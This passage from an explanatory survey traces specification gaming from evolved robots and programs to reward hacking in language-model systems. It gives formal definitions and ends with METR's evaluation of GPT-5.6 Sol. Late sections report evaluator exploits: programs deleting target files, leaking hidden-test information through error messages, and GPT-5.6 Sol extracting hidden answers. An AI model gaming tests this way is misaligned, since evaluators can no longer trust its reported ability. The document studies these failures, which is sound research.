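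Changing one verb can matter as much as inventing a detail. In the 62-entry copy, the repair program GenProg "learns to delete the target output files" that the computer compared its results with. In the version by Lehman and colleagues, a single candidate program deleted the files when it ran, and the faulty test then gave perfect scores to that program and all its peers. Because all the scores were equal, selection did not favour the program that had deleted the files. "Learns" suggests a strategy that spread because it gave programs an advantage, but the original account is closer to an accident that broke the test.

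*Specification Gaming Examples* describes a bicycle that learned to "circle around the goal", and credits Gwern Branwen, who compiled one of the older lists. The path it describes would not have earned the reward for getting closer to the goal, because a bicycle on a circle centred on the goal stays at the same distance from it. The exploit is still plausible, since a circle centred somewhere else would collect the reward.

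A retelling sometimes preserves more detail than the popular version. The list's entry on the shuttling Lego robot credits Peter Vamplew, who is best placed to know what happened because his 2004 paper is the original source. The entry explains that the robot could only turn left, turn right or go forward, and that it reversed along the straight section by alternating left and right turns.

Other changes in retelling are small. *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, includes an evolved tic-tac-toe player among failures observed "in research settings". According to the 2018 collection, the program played in a student competition at the University of Texas in 1997, where it won games by making moves so far away that its opponents ran out of memory.

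The collections also contain copying errors. One entry in the 62-entry copy describes a game in which simulated creatures gained energy by suffocating themselves. *Goal Misgeneralisation* keeps the entry's title and source but describes a different simulation, in which creatures bred in order to eat their young.

### Spinning and the charger

Floreano and Mondada foresaw that a Khepera might spin on the spot or stay on the charger, but they did not report that either behaviour evolved. Neither prediction appears as an observed exploit in the 2018 collection's two categories of exploits or in either copy of Krakovna's list.

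A careless summary could easily do so, because several real observations resemble them: the circling Kheperas, the untrained ones that rotated on the spot, the one that waited on a disabled charger, and Watson and Ficici's robots that spun towards a light. Krakovna's list also includes "Half Cheetah spinning", about a simulated runner that exploited a numerical error. The runner had no wheels and was trained by reinforcement learning.

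### The evidence for each case

The table grades the main cases by the best evidence for each. "Derived" means that the score follows from the formula, and "foreseen" means that the experimenters expected the behaviour. "Data" means that someone reported scores or counts from the runs. "First-hand" means that a person involved described what happened, and "retold" means that the account comes from someone else.

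| Case | Best evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Khepera spinning on the spot under V(1 − i) | derived and foreseen | no known report that it evolved |
| Khepera circling under V(1 − i) | first-hand | one paragraph, without scores or number of runs |
| Khepera staying on a working charger | foreseen | no known report that it evolved |
| Simulated robot that occupied the only charging station | data | low score; number of runs with this behaviour not given |
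| Simulated Khepera rocking back and forth | data | one type of controller in one simulator |
| Hobbyist's simulated robots circling under the full formula | data | home-made simulator and weak selection |
| Sims's falling creatures | first-hand, with video | number of runs not given |
| Sims's twitching swimmers and self-colliding jumpers | first-hand | number of runs not given |
| Krčah's towers and somersaulting poles | first-hand, with video and a few measurements | frequency given only as "occasionally" for the towers |
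| Cheney's vibrating soft robots | first-hand, with pictures | fitness formula and number of runs not given |
| Robots that walked up walls | first-hand | score in use at the time not given |
| Lego robot that reversed | first-hand | reward formula not given |
| Bicycle that circled | retold | the summary puts the circle in the wrong place |

A case is stronger when it has both a calculation showing that the behaviour would score well and a first-hand account that it evolved. Simple mechanics shows that a tall body can earn points by falling, and Sims's account establishes that such bodies evolved. Spinning on the spot is supported only by a calculation, and the physical Khepera robots under the same fitness formula circled instead.

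## What comparisons of fitness functions show

Collections of exploits leave out the experiments that went well, so finding out which kinds of fitness function cause the most trouble requires a comparison. Researchers have sorted fitness functions into classes, and a few have evolved robots for the same task under several fitness functions. Most of them wanted to know which function produces the most capable robots, and they mention exploits mainly as a reason for adding a term to the function.

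### Three dimensions of a fitness function

Nobody can derive a fitness function from a description of the intended behaviour, so experimenters rely on trial and error. Floreano and Urzelai proposed a "fitness space" with three dimensions to make fitness functions easier to compare.

The first dimension runs from functional to behavioural. A functional measure scores how the controller works, and a behavioural one scores what the robot does as a result. Lewis and Fagg, for example, began evolving a walking robot by scoring how closely its controller's oscillations matched a chosen frequency and amplitude. A behavioural score for the same robot would be the distance it covered. Functional scores can produce exactly the movement the designer had in mind, but they fail when the hardware changes, for instance when a worn wheel pulls the robot to one side. With a behavioural score, evolution can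 compensate for the worn wheel, but it may also produce a robot that crawls instead of walking.

The second dimension is whether the quantity being measured is internal, meaning the robot could measure it itself, or external. A robot can read its own battery level, but measuring its exact distance from an obstacle requires an overhead camera or another outside device. In a simulator the programmer has both numbers, so the difference is easy to overlook until the experiment moves to a real robot.

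The third dimension, from explicit to implicit, is how many constraints the experimenter imposes. Floreano and Urzelai estimate this roughly by counting the terms in the fitness function. An implicit function has few terms and leaves most of the selection pressure to the environment, as in the recharging experiment, where a battery and a patch of black paint replaced the straightness term.

Floreano and Urzelai place conventional optimisation at the corner of this space where fitness functions are functional, external and explicit. They prefer the opposite corner, which is for robots that organise their own behaviour. Applying these labels takes some judgement. Silva and colleagues give wheel speed as an example of a functional measure, whereas Floreano and Urzelai call the state of a walking robot's motors behavioural.

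### Two ways to score a walking robot

To show how the dimensions work, Floreano and Urzelai compare two imaginary fitness functions for a robot with legs:

f₁ = 2a + b·d

f₂ = c + d

Here *a* rewards a prescribed rhythm in the leg controller, *b* is the distance covered, *c* is the current sent to the motors, and *d* is high when the robot's belly stays off the floor. The first function is more explicit, more external and more functional than the second. Floreano and Urzelai expect it to produce efficient gaits of a specific kind, but only with more generations and a larger population. They warn that the second may produce robots that "dance" without moving forward much.

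They give no numbers, so the values for the robots in the table below are invented. Each variable runs from 0 to 1.

| Imaginary robot | a | b | c | d | f₁ | f₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walks in the prescribed rhythm | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| Walks farther in a different rhythm | 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Dances on the spot in the prescribed rhythm | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
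| Dances on the spot in a different rhythm | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Stands still with its belly off the floor | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.0 |

The warning about f₂ is justified, since both dancing robots receive the maximum score. But f₁ has a similar loophole, which Floreano and Urzelai don't mention. Because f₁ gives extra weight to rhythm, a robot that dances in the prescribed rhythm scores 2.0, well above the 1.4 of the robot that walks farthest.

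Deleting the rhythm term would leave b·d, under which robots that dance instead of walking score nothing and the robot that walks farthest scores highest. But a random controller seldom moves a legged body anywhere with its belly clear of the floor, so almost every robot in the first generation would also score nothing. The rhythm term helps evolution start by giving those robots something to improve, but it also lets robots score by dancing.

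### Predators scored by time and by distance

Floreano and Urzelai also describe a comparison of two fitness functions for evolving predators and prey. Cliff and Miller scored simulated predators and prey by the distance between them, an external measure. Floreano's group instead used time, which the robots could measure with their own clocks. Prey robots scored higher the longer they avoided contact, and predators scored higher the sooner they made contact.

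The group then repeated the experiment in simulation, evolved both species on the time score, and calculated how the best individuals would have scored on distance. Almost all the best prey did equally well on both measures. The predators all scored very low on distance, although they were good at catching prey. Some waited beside a wall, and others attacked only when the prey was moving in a certain direction. The prey was twice as fast as the predator, so steady pursuit would usually have failed.

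The comparison shows that the distance score would have underrated successful hunters. It would also have overrated a predator that stayed beside a cornered prey without touching it. Distance had seemed a natural measure because a human observer expects a predator to chase. No predators in this comparison evolved on the distance score, so the comparison doesn't show how such predators would have behaved.

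### Seven classes of fitness function

Nelson and colleagues sort fitness functions into seven classes, ordered by how much knowledge of the solution the designer builds in. The last column of the table shows the number of papers they list in each class.

| Class | What the robot earns points for | Prior knowledge | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | matching a set of correct examples | very high | not listed |
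| Behavioural | acting in ways the designer thinks the task needs | high | 10 |
| Functional incremental | a simple ability first, then harder ones | moderate to high | 5 |
| Tailored | partial or full success, often with behavioural terms added | moderate | 24 |
| Environmental incremental | the same achievement in harder and harder surroundings | moderate | 2 |
| Competitive | doing better than opponents in the same arena | very low to moderate | 2 |
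| Aggregate | success at the whole task, however achieved | very low | 10 |

The word "behavioural" has a different meaning in each scheme, which can mislead anyone who reads both. Floreano and Urzelai call distance covered a behavioural measure because it is an effect of the controller. Nelson and colleagues call it aggregate, at least if the task is simply to travel, and keep "behavioural" for terms that measure how a robot acts.

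The two schemes also treat the recharging experiment differently. Floreano's tutorial slides use V(1 − i) to illustrate how a simpler function can work in a richer environment. Nelson and colleagues put the function in the behavioural class, the second highest for prior knowledge, because it measures wheel speeds and sensor readings, not whether the robot reached the charger. Both descriptions are accurate, since a short formula can still prescribe a way of moving.

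Nelson and colleagues' main finding in their survey is that much of the field selected for solutions the researchers already had in mind. Of the 53 papers listed, 34 used tailored or behavioural functions. All ten papers with aggregate functions date from 2000 to 2004, and Nelson and colleagues take them as a sign that many of the earlier, more complicated formulas were unnecessary for simple tasks.

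The tasks in those ten papers were simple. Eight required a robot to move its body, one required it to generate lift by flapping its wings, and one required it to push a ball. The winged robot never lifted its full weight. Several of the robots had no sensors. Across the whole survey, the most complex evolved behaviours combined three or four abilities.

### The same task under different formulas

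The survey includes enough wheeled robots evolved to drive around without hitting things that their fitness functions can be roughly compared. Floreano and Mondada penalised turning using the square root of the difference between the wheel speeds. According to Nelson and colleagues, Lund and Miglino squared that difference instead. Marocco and Floreano added the two speeds, subtracted their difference and used no sensor term. Ziegler and Banzhaf went furthest and only minimised the difference between the wheel speeds.

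The next table gives the scores for four movements in open space under these formulas. The scores are scaled as in the earlier calculations, with a maximum of 1, and the last formula is reversed so that higher is better.

| Formula | Straight at full speed | 15 cm circle | Spin on the spot | Standing still |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floreano and Mondada: V(1 − √Δv)(1 − i) | 1 | 0.375 | 0 | 0 |
| Lund and Miglino: V(1 − Δv²)(1 − i) | 1 | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |
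| Marocco and Floreano: (*l* + *r* − \|*l* − *r*\|)/2 | 1 | 0.5 | −1 | 0 |
| Ziegler and Banzhaf: 1 − Δv | 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 1 |

Lund and Miglino's fitness function gives a robot driving in a tight circle nearly twice the score that Floreano and Mondada's does, yet Lund and Miglino's Khepera robots reportedly navigated reliably after 200 generations in simulation and 20 on the real robot. Ziegler and Banzhaf's function gives the maximum score for standing still, but their robots learned to drive around and avoid obstacles in 160 generations. This is perhaps because their controllers rarely stopped both wheels, though Nelson and colleagues do not discuss it.

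A fitness function with an obvious loophole often works anyway, but it is hard to tell how often from a survey of mostly successful experiments. One of the few rates comes from Nordin and colleagues, who evolved obstacle avoidance 100 times in simulation and obtained useful controllers in 82 runs. The survey does not describe what the robots did in the other 18.

Legged robots can also learn to walk without a separate fitness term for each part of walking. Earon and colleagues put a six-legged robot on a treadmill, scored only the distance it walked, and had working gaits after 23 generations. Gomi and Ide multiplied four terms together, for leg strides, motor current, balance and keeping the belly off the ground, and had efficient gaits within 50 generations. The robots and controllers were different, so we can't tell from the generation counts which fitness function is faster.

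Two experiments on a harder task differ in a similar way. Nolfi evolved a Khepera to pick up pegs and drop them outside an arena, using a scoring procedure so detailed that only one overall strategy could earn a good score. The best controllers succeeded in more than 90 per cent of attempts, both in simulation and on the real robot. Nakamura's simulated robot learned almost the same task but was scored only on the time left when it finished. Nakamura instead guided the learning by making the starting conditions easier at first. For the first 100 generations the robot started with the peg already in its gripper, for the next 400 the peg lay directly in front of it, and only in the last 100 did the robot start from a random place.

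### The case for more terms

Doncieux, Mouret and Bredeche (2009), in *Exploring New Horizons in Evolutionary Design of Robots*, explain why experimenters add terms to fitness functions. It is easy to separate robots that can do a task from robots that can't, and usually easy to rank the successful ones by speed. It is hard to rank robots that all fail. Early in evolution the whole population fails, and the ranking has to favour the robots whose descendants could succeed.

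When obstacle avoidance is scored by the number of collisions, the best robot is one that never moves. If the experimenter forces it to move, turning round in a safe area is still easier than learning to use the sensors. Circling and spinning on the spot are attractive under V(1 − i) for much the same reason.

An aggregate score has the opposite weakness, because it may not distinguish better failures from worse ones. Suppose one random controller in 10,000 can collect a peg and deliver it. A first generation of 100 controllers then has about a 1 per cent chance of containing one, and otherwise every controller scores zero. Nelson and colleagues say that this difficulty, known as the bootstrap problem, led researchers to dismiss aggregate selection until about 2000.

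Researchers tend to add rules to even the simplest fitness functions once they know which wrong behaviours to expect. Macinnes and Paolo evolved robot bodies and controllers and scored them by distance, but let each robot settle before the measurement began, because otherwise it could earn points by falling. Sims had needed the same precaution a decade earlier. Capi and Doya's robot had to visit three places in a fixed order. It gained a point for each correct arrival and lost one for each wrong arrival, and a robot that only spun in place received −30 points.

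Without the penalty for spinning, selection would have favoured robots that spin over robots that at least find the three places. A spinning robot reaches none of the places and would score zero. A robot that moves about at random, and is equally likely to arrive at any of them, is right about one time in three and loses a third of a point per arrival on average. With the penalty, it would need to make about 90 random arrivals to score as badly as a spinning robot.

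### The case for fewer

Each added term needs a weight, and the weight may have effects nobody intended. Simões and Barone started each robot with 4,096 points. A robot earned 10 for every second of forward movement, lost 30 for every forward command that lasted less than 15 seconds, and lost 10 for every collision while driving forward. Under these rules, as Nelson and colleagues report them in their survey, a robot that drives forward for two seconds loses 10 points overall even if it hits nothing. In an arena too small for runs of more than three seconds, a robot would do better to turn on the spot. The real robots learned to maximise the score within 200 generations, though the survey doesn't describe how they moved.

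Adding a term to a fitness function can also create a loophole. Matellán and colleagues wanted small controllers, so they divided a navigation score by the number of rules each one used. Under the formula as printed in the survey, a one-rule controller that drives the 15 cm circle scores 0.56, while a five-rule controller that drives straight through open space scores 0.2. Here too, the robots learned to travel without collisions by the 60th generation.

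How the terms combine matters as much as their weights. If one robot scores 0.9 for speed and 0.1 for safety, and another scores 0.5 for each, adding the terms makes them equal. Multiplying them gives 0.09 and 0.25, so the second robot scores nearly three times as high. Floreano and Urzelai also write that many terms create more local maxima, such as the one that held back some of the charging swarms, and may make the task too hard for a random first generation. Extra terms therefore solve the bootstrap problem only if early robots can satisfy some of them.

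Nelson and colleagues also object that a detailed fitness function may give the designer only the expected behaviour. They say that the behaviour of Jakobi's eight-legged walker, which was scored separately for each situation, "cannot be considered to have been truly learned". In their view, he had indirectly programmed a known solution. This matters little to someone who wants a robot to walk across a room, but it is important if the hope is to evolve controllers for tasks that people don't know how to solve, because nobody can write a detailed function for those tasks.

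Taken to its logical end, this argument means dropping the fitness function and letting robots reproduce if they survive. Nelson and colleagues calculate that doing this with 50 physical robots for 100 generations, with half failing in each, would wreck 2,500 machines. Selecting for survival would also leave loopholes, because a robot can survive very well by staying parked on a working charger.

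Explicit fitness functions close the loopholes their designers have thought of, but their extra terms can introduce mistakes that implicit functions avoid. Advocates of each kind have yet to show that theirs produces fewer exploits. That would require running many evolutions with each kind, observing how the winning robots behave and counting the exploits.

### Experiments that changed only the formula

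The nearest thing to such a test in the survey is an experiment by Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper and colleagues, in which a Khepera had to push a box towards a light. They evolved separate populations of 30 neural networks under four fitness functions:

- the distance the box moved, minus half the final distance between box and robot;
- the same two quantities, measured as changes at every step;
- the readings of the two front proximity sensors, plus a term for light;
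- the same two readings, plus terms for driving fast and straight.

The first two functions are external and the last two internal. All four populations settled on a solution within 250 generations, and the experimenters judged the robots evolved under the first function to be the best. Nelson and colleagues point out that this function also contained the least prior knowledge, which suggests that the designers' ideas about a good solution had not helped. They caution that the result was not statistically significant.

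Summed over a trial, the second function gives the distance the box moved minus half the change in the distance between box and robot. This differs from the first function only by half the starting distance. If every robot starts equally far from the box, the two functions rank all behaviours in the same order, and any difference in the results is probably due largely to chance. This would not hold if the experimenters measured the box's movement differently in the two cases, such as in a straight line in one and along its path in the other.

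The formulas have different loopholes. As the survey gives it, the first doesn't include the light, so a robot scores just as much for pushing the box the wrong way. The fourth doesn't include the box, so a robot pressing straight against a wall, which would activate its front sensors, could get full marks if the computer used the commanded wheel speeds. Nelson and colleagues don't report that any robot did this.

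In *The Effect of Fitness Function Design on Performance in Evolutionary Robotics*, Divband Soorati and Hamann (2015) used four of the seven classes of fitness function to evolve simulated robots for several tasks, including obstacle avoidance and periodic return to a goal. They used NEAT, an algorithm that evolves the structure of a neural network along with its weights. They compared the classes by how quickly evolution converged and how well the controllers could adapt.

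It matters to test robots on fitness functions other than the one used to evolve them, because every robot tends to score well on its own. A Khepera robot that drives in circles scores well under V(1 − i) but poorly once the formula includes the straightness term. Divband Soorati and Hamann conclude that more prior knowledge can make a task easier, and that researchers should consider the class of fitness function when they compare studies. This supports one half of the argument for explicit functions, that they help evolution find a solution, but does not address whether they prevent exploits.

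### Ways around the choice

Some researchers have looked for methods that avoid choosing between many and few terms in the fitness function. These methods address different problems, and solving one can leave the others unsolved.

Gradually making the environment harder, as in Nakamura's peg experiment, addresses the bootstrap problem, and so does using a temporary score. Nelson and Grant evolved teams of robots that competed to find each other's goal in a maze. While no controller in the population could win a game, they scored controllers on distance travelled, with penalties for getting stuck and for impossible motor commands. Once one could win, only wins, draws and losses counted. After 450 generations, the best controllers could compete with hand-designed ones. Evolution has less time to exploit a score that applies only at the start, but the final score must still reward the intended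 behaviour.

The weights in a fitness function are a separate problem. *Advantages of Task-Specific Multi-Objective Optimisation in Evolutionary Robotics* describes a fitness function with several behavioural terms as a multi-objective problem whose objectives the designer has merged into one score in advance. A multi-objective algorithm keeps the objectives separate. It ranks one robot above another only if the first is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. Otherwise, it treats them as alternatives. A robot that scores 0.5 for speed and 0.5 for safety therefore ranks above one that scores 0.4 for each, but not above one that scores 0.9 for speed and 0.1 for safety.

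Scoring speed and safety separately avoids having to decide how much safety a unit of speed is worth, but it doesn't remove exploits. A robot that never moves has a perfect safety score, so only a robot that moves and is just as safe can displace it. If every moving robot takes some risk, the motionless one stays among the alternatives.

A score can also mislead even when the goal is right. If a robot has to reach a place behind a wall, its straight-line distance from that place is a poor measure of its progress. *Investigating an A star Algorithm Based Fitness Function* (2018) evolved bodies and controllers for navigation, and used A*, a standard algorithm for finding a short route on a map, to design the score. In most cases this produced fitter robots than a score based on distance alone, but performance varied so much that the results were inconclusive. The method also requires a map,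 so the score is external.

### Novelty search

Lehman and Stanley introduced novelty search, the method Gomes and colleagues used on their charging swarms. It deals with misleading scores by rewarding only new behaviour, not progress. Silva and colleagues explain it with a robot in a maze, where the behaviour is the robot's final position. A robot that finishes in a part of the maze where few others have finished counts as novel and leaves more offspring.

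Suppose a dead end in a maze brings a robot to within 20 cm of the goal, while the only open route first leads it 1.5 metres away. If robots are scored on how close they are to the goal, those in the dead end score higher than every robot that has started along the open route. Selection fills the population with their descendants, and mutation's changes are too small to get them out. Researchers call such a maze deceptive.

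Another fitness function scores each robot by the average distance from its final position to the three nearest final positions of earlier robots. Once 20 robots have finished within 5 cm of each other in the dead end, another that finishes among them scores less than 5 cm. A robot that finishes 30 cm farther along the open route than any earlier robot scores at least 30 cm. Selection therefore stops favouring the dead end, and the population spreads along the route until a robot reaches the goal.

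The goal in this maze was correct, but following rising scores did not lead the robot to it. Novelty search solves that problem, though it can't fix a badly stated goal. If a designer wants a robot to explore a room but picks the winner by distance driven, novelty search may well find both a robot that tours the room and one that circles in the middle, and the designer will pick whichever drove farther.

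Later methods combine novelty with fitness. In some that Silva and colleagues describe, a robot competes only with others that behave similarly, so the search does not eliminate unusual robots too early and improves each kind of behaviour. But selection within each group still uses the fitness function, so it still favours the robot that best exploits that function.

Novelty search also depends on how behaviour is measured. If only the final position counts, a robot that spins on the spot is no different from one that stands still, and after the first few neither is novel. A measure based on wheel speeds would treat spinning at each new speed as novel. *Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search* (2011) examines this choice and argues that controllers likely to lead the search in similar directions should count as behaving similarly, so that the search doesn't explore the same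 ground repeatedly.

The designer's knowledge returns in the choice of how to describe behaviour. *Discovering Evolutionary Stepping Stones* (2017) notes that researchers could in principle use any description, but usually design one that matches a fitness measure. Gomes and colleagues did so with the charging swarms. They described behaviour by the number of survivors and their average energy, which were also the two parts of the fitness function.

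## What these cases share with specification gaming in later AI systems

The circling Kheperas and the robots stuck in a maze's dead end failed for the same reason. The experimenter wanted one thing but measured another, selection depended only on the measurement, and some behaviour that was easy to reach scored well without achieving the goal. The same problem can arise without robots or evolution, as in reinforcement learning, where a reward takes the place of the fitness score. Vié and colleagues consider evolutionary methods and reinforcement learning closely related, although a genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidates while many other methods improve a single learner step by step.

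A boat in a video game is the nearest counterpart to the circling Khepera. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to the 2018 collection of anecdotes, retells how researchers at OpenAI trained a learner on the racing game CoastRunners in 2016. The game gave points for hitting targets, and the researchers assumed that the score would reflect finishing the race. Instead, the boat turned in a large circle in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. It kept catching fire and crashing into other boats, but its average score was 20 per cent higher than that of human players. Dharna and colleagues add that the boat would probably not have circled on a course without a lagoon, so the loophole depended on the course as well as the reward. Similarly, the corridor formula works in a narrow loop but would be easy to exploit in a large empty room.

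Lehman and colleagues compare such exploits to two older observations about human institutions. Goodhart's law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about monetary policy in 1975. It is usually summarized as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Campbell's law, named after the social scientist Donald Campbell, is that the more people rely on a social statistic to make decisions, the more likely it is to be corrupted and to distort the activity it is supposed to track. Universities that reject their most qualified applicants to look selective are an example of both.

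The people in these examples know about the measure and respond to it. A Khepera robot has no information about its score, but selection has the same effect because it copies whichever controllers score well. Wheel speed is a good indicator of travel for robots that drive along a corridor. But strong selection for wheel speed favours any robot that can turn its wheels fast, including robots whose wheel speed doesn't indicate travel.

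### A formal definition, applied to the Khepera

Goodhart's law is a warning, not a test that someone could apply to a particular formula. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, supplied such a test. Reward hacking is the usual name for specification gaming in a system trained on a reward, and some researchers use the two terms interchangeably. Skalse and colleagues call any rule for choosing actions a policy; a robot's policy is its controller. They write J₁(π) for the total reward that policy π earns on average under one reward function, and J₂(π) for what it earns under another. The two reward functions are hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

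J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

The two functions rank the two policies in opposite orders. If they never do this for any two policies, raising one score can never lower the other, and the pair of functions is unhackable.

The score V(1 − i) is hackable with respect to the distance a Khepera travels along the corridor, because a robot can raise its score while travelling less. Away from the walls, a robot navigating at 48 mm per second scores 0.6 and covers 1.15 metres in a trial, while a robot spinning at full speed scores 1 and covers no distance.

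The full formula ranks these two robots correctly, but it is hackable too. A robot that spins at four ninths of full speed scores about 0.15, while one that creeps straight ahead at 10 mm per second and covers 24 cm scores only 0.125. This misranking did no harm, because both robots score so badly that selection soon replaces them. Skalse and colleagues likewise caution that hackability, as they define it, "is far from a guarantee of hacking".

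Their main theorem explains why it is so hard to find a formula that passes the test. If the set of policies includes every possible policy, including those that choose actions at random, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same score. Other unhackable pairs are possible if the set of policies is finite. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean any combination of three equally important rooms. A reward that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable because it never reverses the true order. If the reward counts only the attic, it is hackable, because cleaning just the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms.

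These theorems apply only loosely to a Khepera. They assume a finite number of situations and actions, but the robot's sensor readings and wheel speeds vary almost continuously. The 20 numbers in a corridor network can also encode only some of the possible controllers.

### Objections and later definitions

Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict. It treats a low score with a good outcome the same as a high score with a bad outcome, although complicated behaviour of the first kind is hardly a danger. Their example is a robot that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes.

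Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, object that almost no realistic reward could be unhackable. They also argue that the terrible behaviour produced by rewarding the exact opposite of the true goal should not count as reward hacking, because the reward was never a reasonable stand-in for that goal. Their own definition therefore starts from a base policy, an ordinary way of behaving. The stand-in must correlate with the true reward in the situations and actions that arise under the base policy. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the stand-in leaves the true reward lower than the base policy would have earned.

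Whether the circling Khepera meets this definition depends on the base policy. If the base policy is a robot that drives along the corridor at varying speeds, wheel speed correlates with progress. A robot that switches to circling then makes less progress than before, so this is reward hacking. If the base policy is a typical random controller from the first generation, which mostly rotates in place, wheel speed is a poor guide to progress. The circling robot is then no worse than the base policy, so the definition excludes it. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that designers usually write a reward with some range of behaviour in mind. This favours the first choice, because Mondada and Floreano were presumably imagining robots that drove.

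Penalising the learner for moving too far from the situations and actions typical of the base policy can also help. Laidlaw and colleagues obtained better true rewards this way in simulations of traffic, epidemics and blood-sugar control, and in training a language model on human feedback. Evolutionary roboticists could not easily do the same, because they begin with random controllers and have no acceptable behaviour to stay close to.

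*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) studies simulator faults by keeping the reward fixed and comparing two versions of the physics. It calls the pair exploitable if one policy beats another under one version but loses to it under the other. Sims's twitching swimmers fit this definition, since they would have outswum a paddling creature in his first simulator but not in real water. The paper proves that one can restate any such case as reward hacking, though not the reverse. It also corrects Skalse and colleagues' result for finite sets of policies, which needs an extra condition to exclude some degenerate cases.

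### Passing a test and disabling it

Evolved software is a useful intermediate example between robots and language models because a program can act on the computer that scores it, as the GenProg cases show.

The program that returned an empty list instead of sorting the numbers did not alter the test. An added requirement that the output contain the numbers from the input would have closed the loophole.

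The program that deleted the target files, which held the correct answers, interfered with the measurement. A better description of a good output would not have helped, since there was nothing left to compare the program's output with. The experimenters needed to protect the files or make the test fail when a file was missing.

Lehman and colleagues describe a third case that falls somewhere between the other two. Another project limited how much processor time a program could use, to prevent endless computation. GenProg produced programs that slept forever and so used almost none. These programs left the limit in place but defeated its purpose. A limit on elapsed time would have stopped them.

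Researchers use the term "reward tampering" for interference with the measurement. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) lists it separately from specification gaming, while Skalse and colleagues treat it as a special case of reward hacking. They note that a reward function could in principle penalise tampering if the information it receives includes the tampering's effects. Dharna and colleagues also find the distinction between a faulty reward and a faulty environment fuzzy. In one of their cases, software agents meant to learn to fight battles in StarCraft II ran out of the area where they had control, and the game's built-in program took over and fought for them. The researchers changed the area's boundary, so Dharna and colleagues class the fault as one in the environment. If the researchers had subtracted points instead, the same behaviour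 would have counted as exploiting the reward.

A Khepera's network could tamper with very little, because its outputs only set the speeds of two wheels. Evolved circuits had more freedom. Dharna and colleagues describe how Bird and Layzell tried in 2002 to evolve a 25 kHz oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal. Some circuits scored highly by picking up and amplifying radio waves from nearby computers. The signal only had to look steady for a sample of 2 milliseconds, or 50 cycles at the target frequency. These circuits did not interfere with the measuring equipment, and a longer sample might have shown that they were not real oscillators.

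### Evolution with a language model

GenProg changed programs more or less blindly. Several newer systems use a language model to write the changes but keep the rest of the evolutionary cycle. In FunSearch, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, the model rewrites promising programs, an automatic evaluator scores the results, and high-scoring programs become the starting point for further changes. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes a later system, AlphaEvolve, in the same terms and calls the evaluator its "fitness function".

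With this method, FunSearch found new solutions to the cap set problem, which asks for the largest set of points in a high-dimensional grid with no three on a line. It also produced exploits much like GenProg's. Alex Novikov, who worked on FunSearch, told Dharna and colleagues that some programs returned complex numbers when the evaluator was meant to receive ordinary ones, or lists in which every entry was the same, resembling GenProg's empty list. Another program found the correct answer in the computer's memory and altered it to make it easier to match, which resembles GenProg's deleted files. Novikov suspects that evolving executable code is more prone to such exploits than evolving more restricted objects.

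AlphaEvolve cannot modify the user's evaluation function, but that function can still have loopholes. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how experts work with the system, reports that candidate programs sometimes raise their scores by returning an unexpected type of data. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) warns that without a smooth, carefully shaped score, the search tends either to stagnate or to exploit the evaluator. Evolutionary roboticists had already encountered both stagnation, which they called the bootstrap problem, and exploitation of the evaluator.

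Some systems also use a language model as the judge, and the search can exploit its errors too. Dharna and colleagues describe two that used MAP-Elites, the algorithm behind the six-legged robot that walked on its elbows. One, ACES, aimed to fill an archive with programming puzzles that required different combinations of skills. One model wrote the puzzles and another labelled the skills. In a run that began with only three puzzles, the first model added comments that listed skills the code did not need, and the second copied those skills into its labels. The archive appeared diverse but contained mostly irrelevant code. The researchers solved the problem by hiding the comments from the labelling model.

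The other system, Rainbow Teaming, searched for prompts that would make a language model give unsafe answers. Its fitness function was a trained classifier's estimate of the probability that an answer was unsafe. The search found prompts so unusual that the classifier rated safe answers as unsafe. Much like the physics code for Sims's swimmers, the classifier was reliable for ordinary cases but wrong for the ones the search produced. Replacing the classifier with a judge that compared answers made the system harder to exploit.

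Like the older anecdotes, these reports give no rates. *AgenticEvolve* (2026) is more informative because it audits all 90 of its reported runs on one group of tasks. In 120 of 131 failed evaluations, the error message revealed where the evaluator was stored, but no program used this information or reconstructed the hidden test data. In two runs, however, a program used deliberate failures to send information back to the language model. One program tried about 150 rules on data it had generated and put their rankings into error messages. The other returned its internal counters in the same way. Both runs were in the "No-analysis" condition, so the trick may have restored an ability that the experimenters had withheld.

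Two runs in 90 is a low rate, and neither program obtained the hidden data. But the rate comes from one system on a few tasks, and other groups may handle such runs differently. In *AlgoEvo* (2026), for example, any run that bypasses the evaluator is invalidated and discarded "rather than reported". This keeps invalid runs out of the results, but readers cannot tell how often they occurred.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and three estimates of its ability

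Exploits can also make it hard to measure what a finished model can do. In June 2026, METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI models, published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). METR wanted to estimate the model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task disallows. It detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on what METR did with such runs:

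| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
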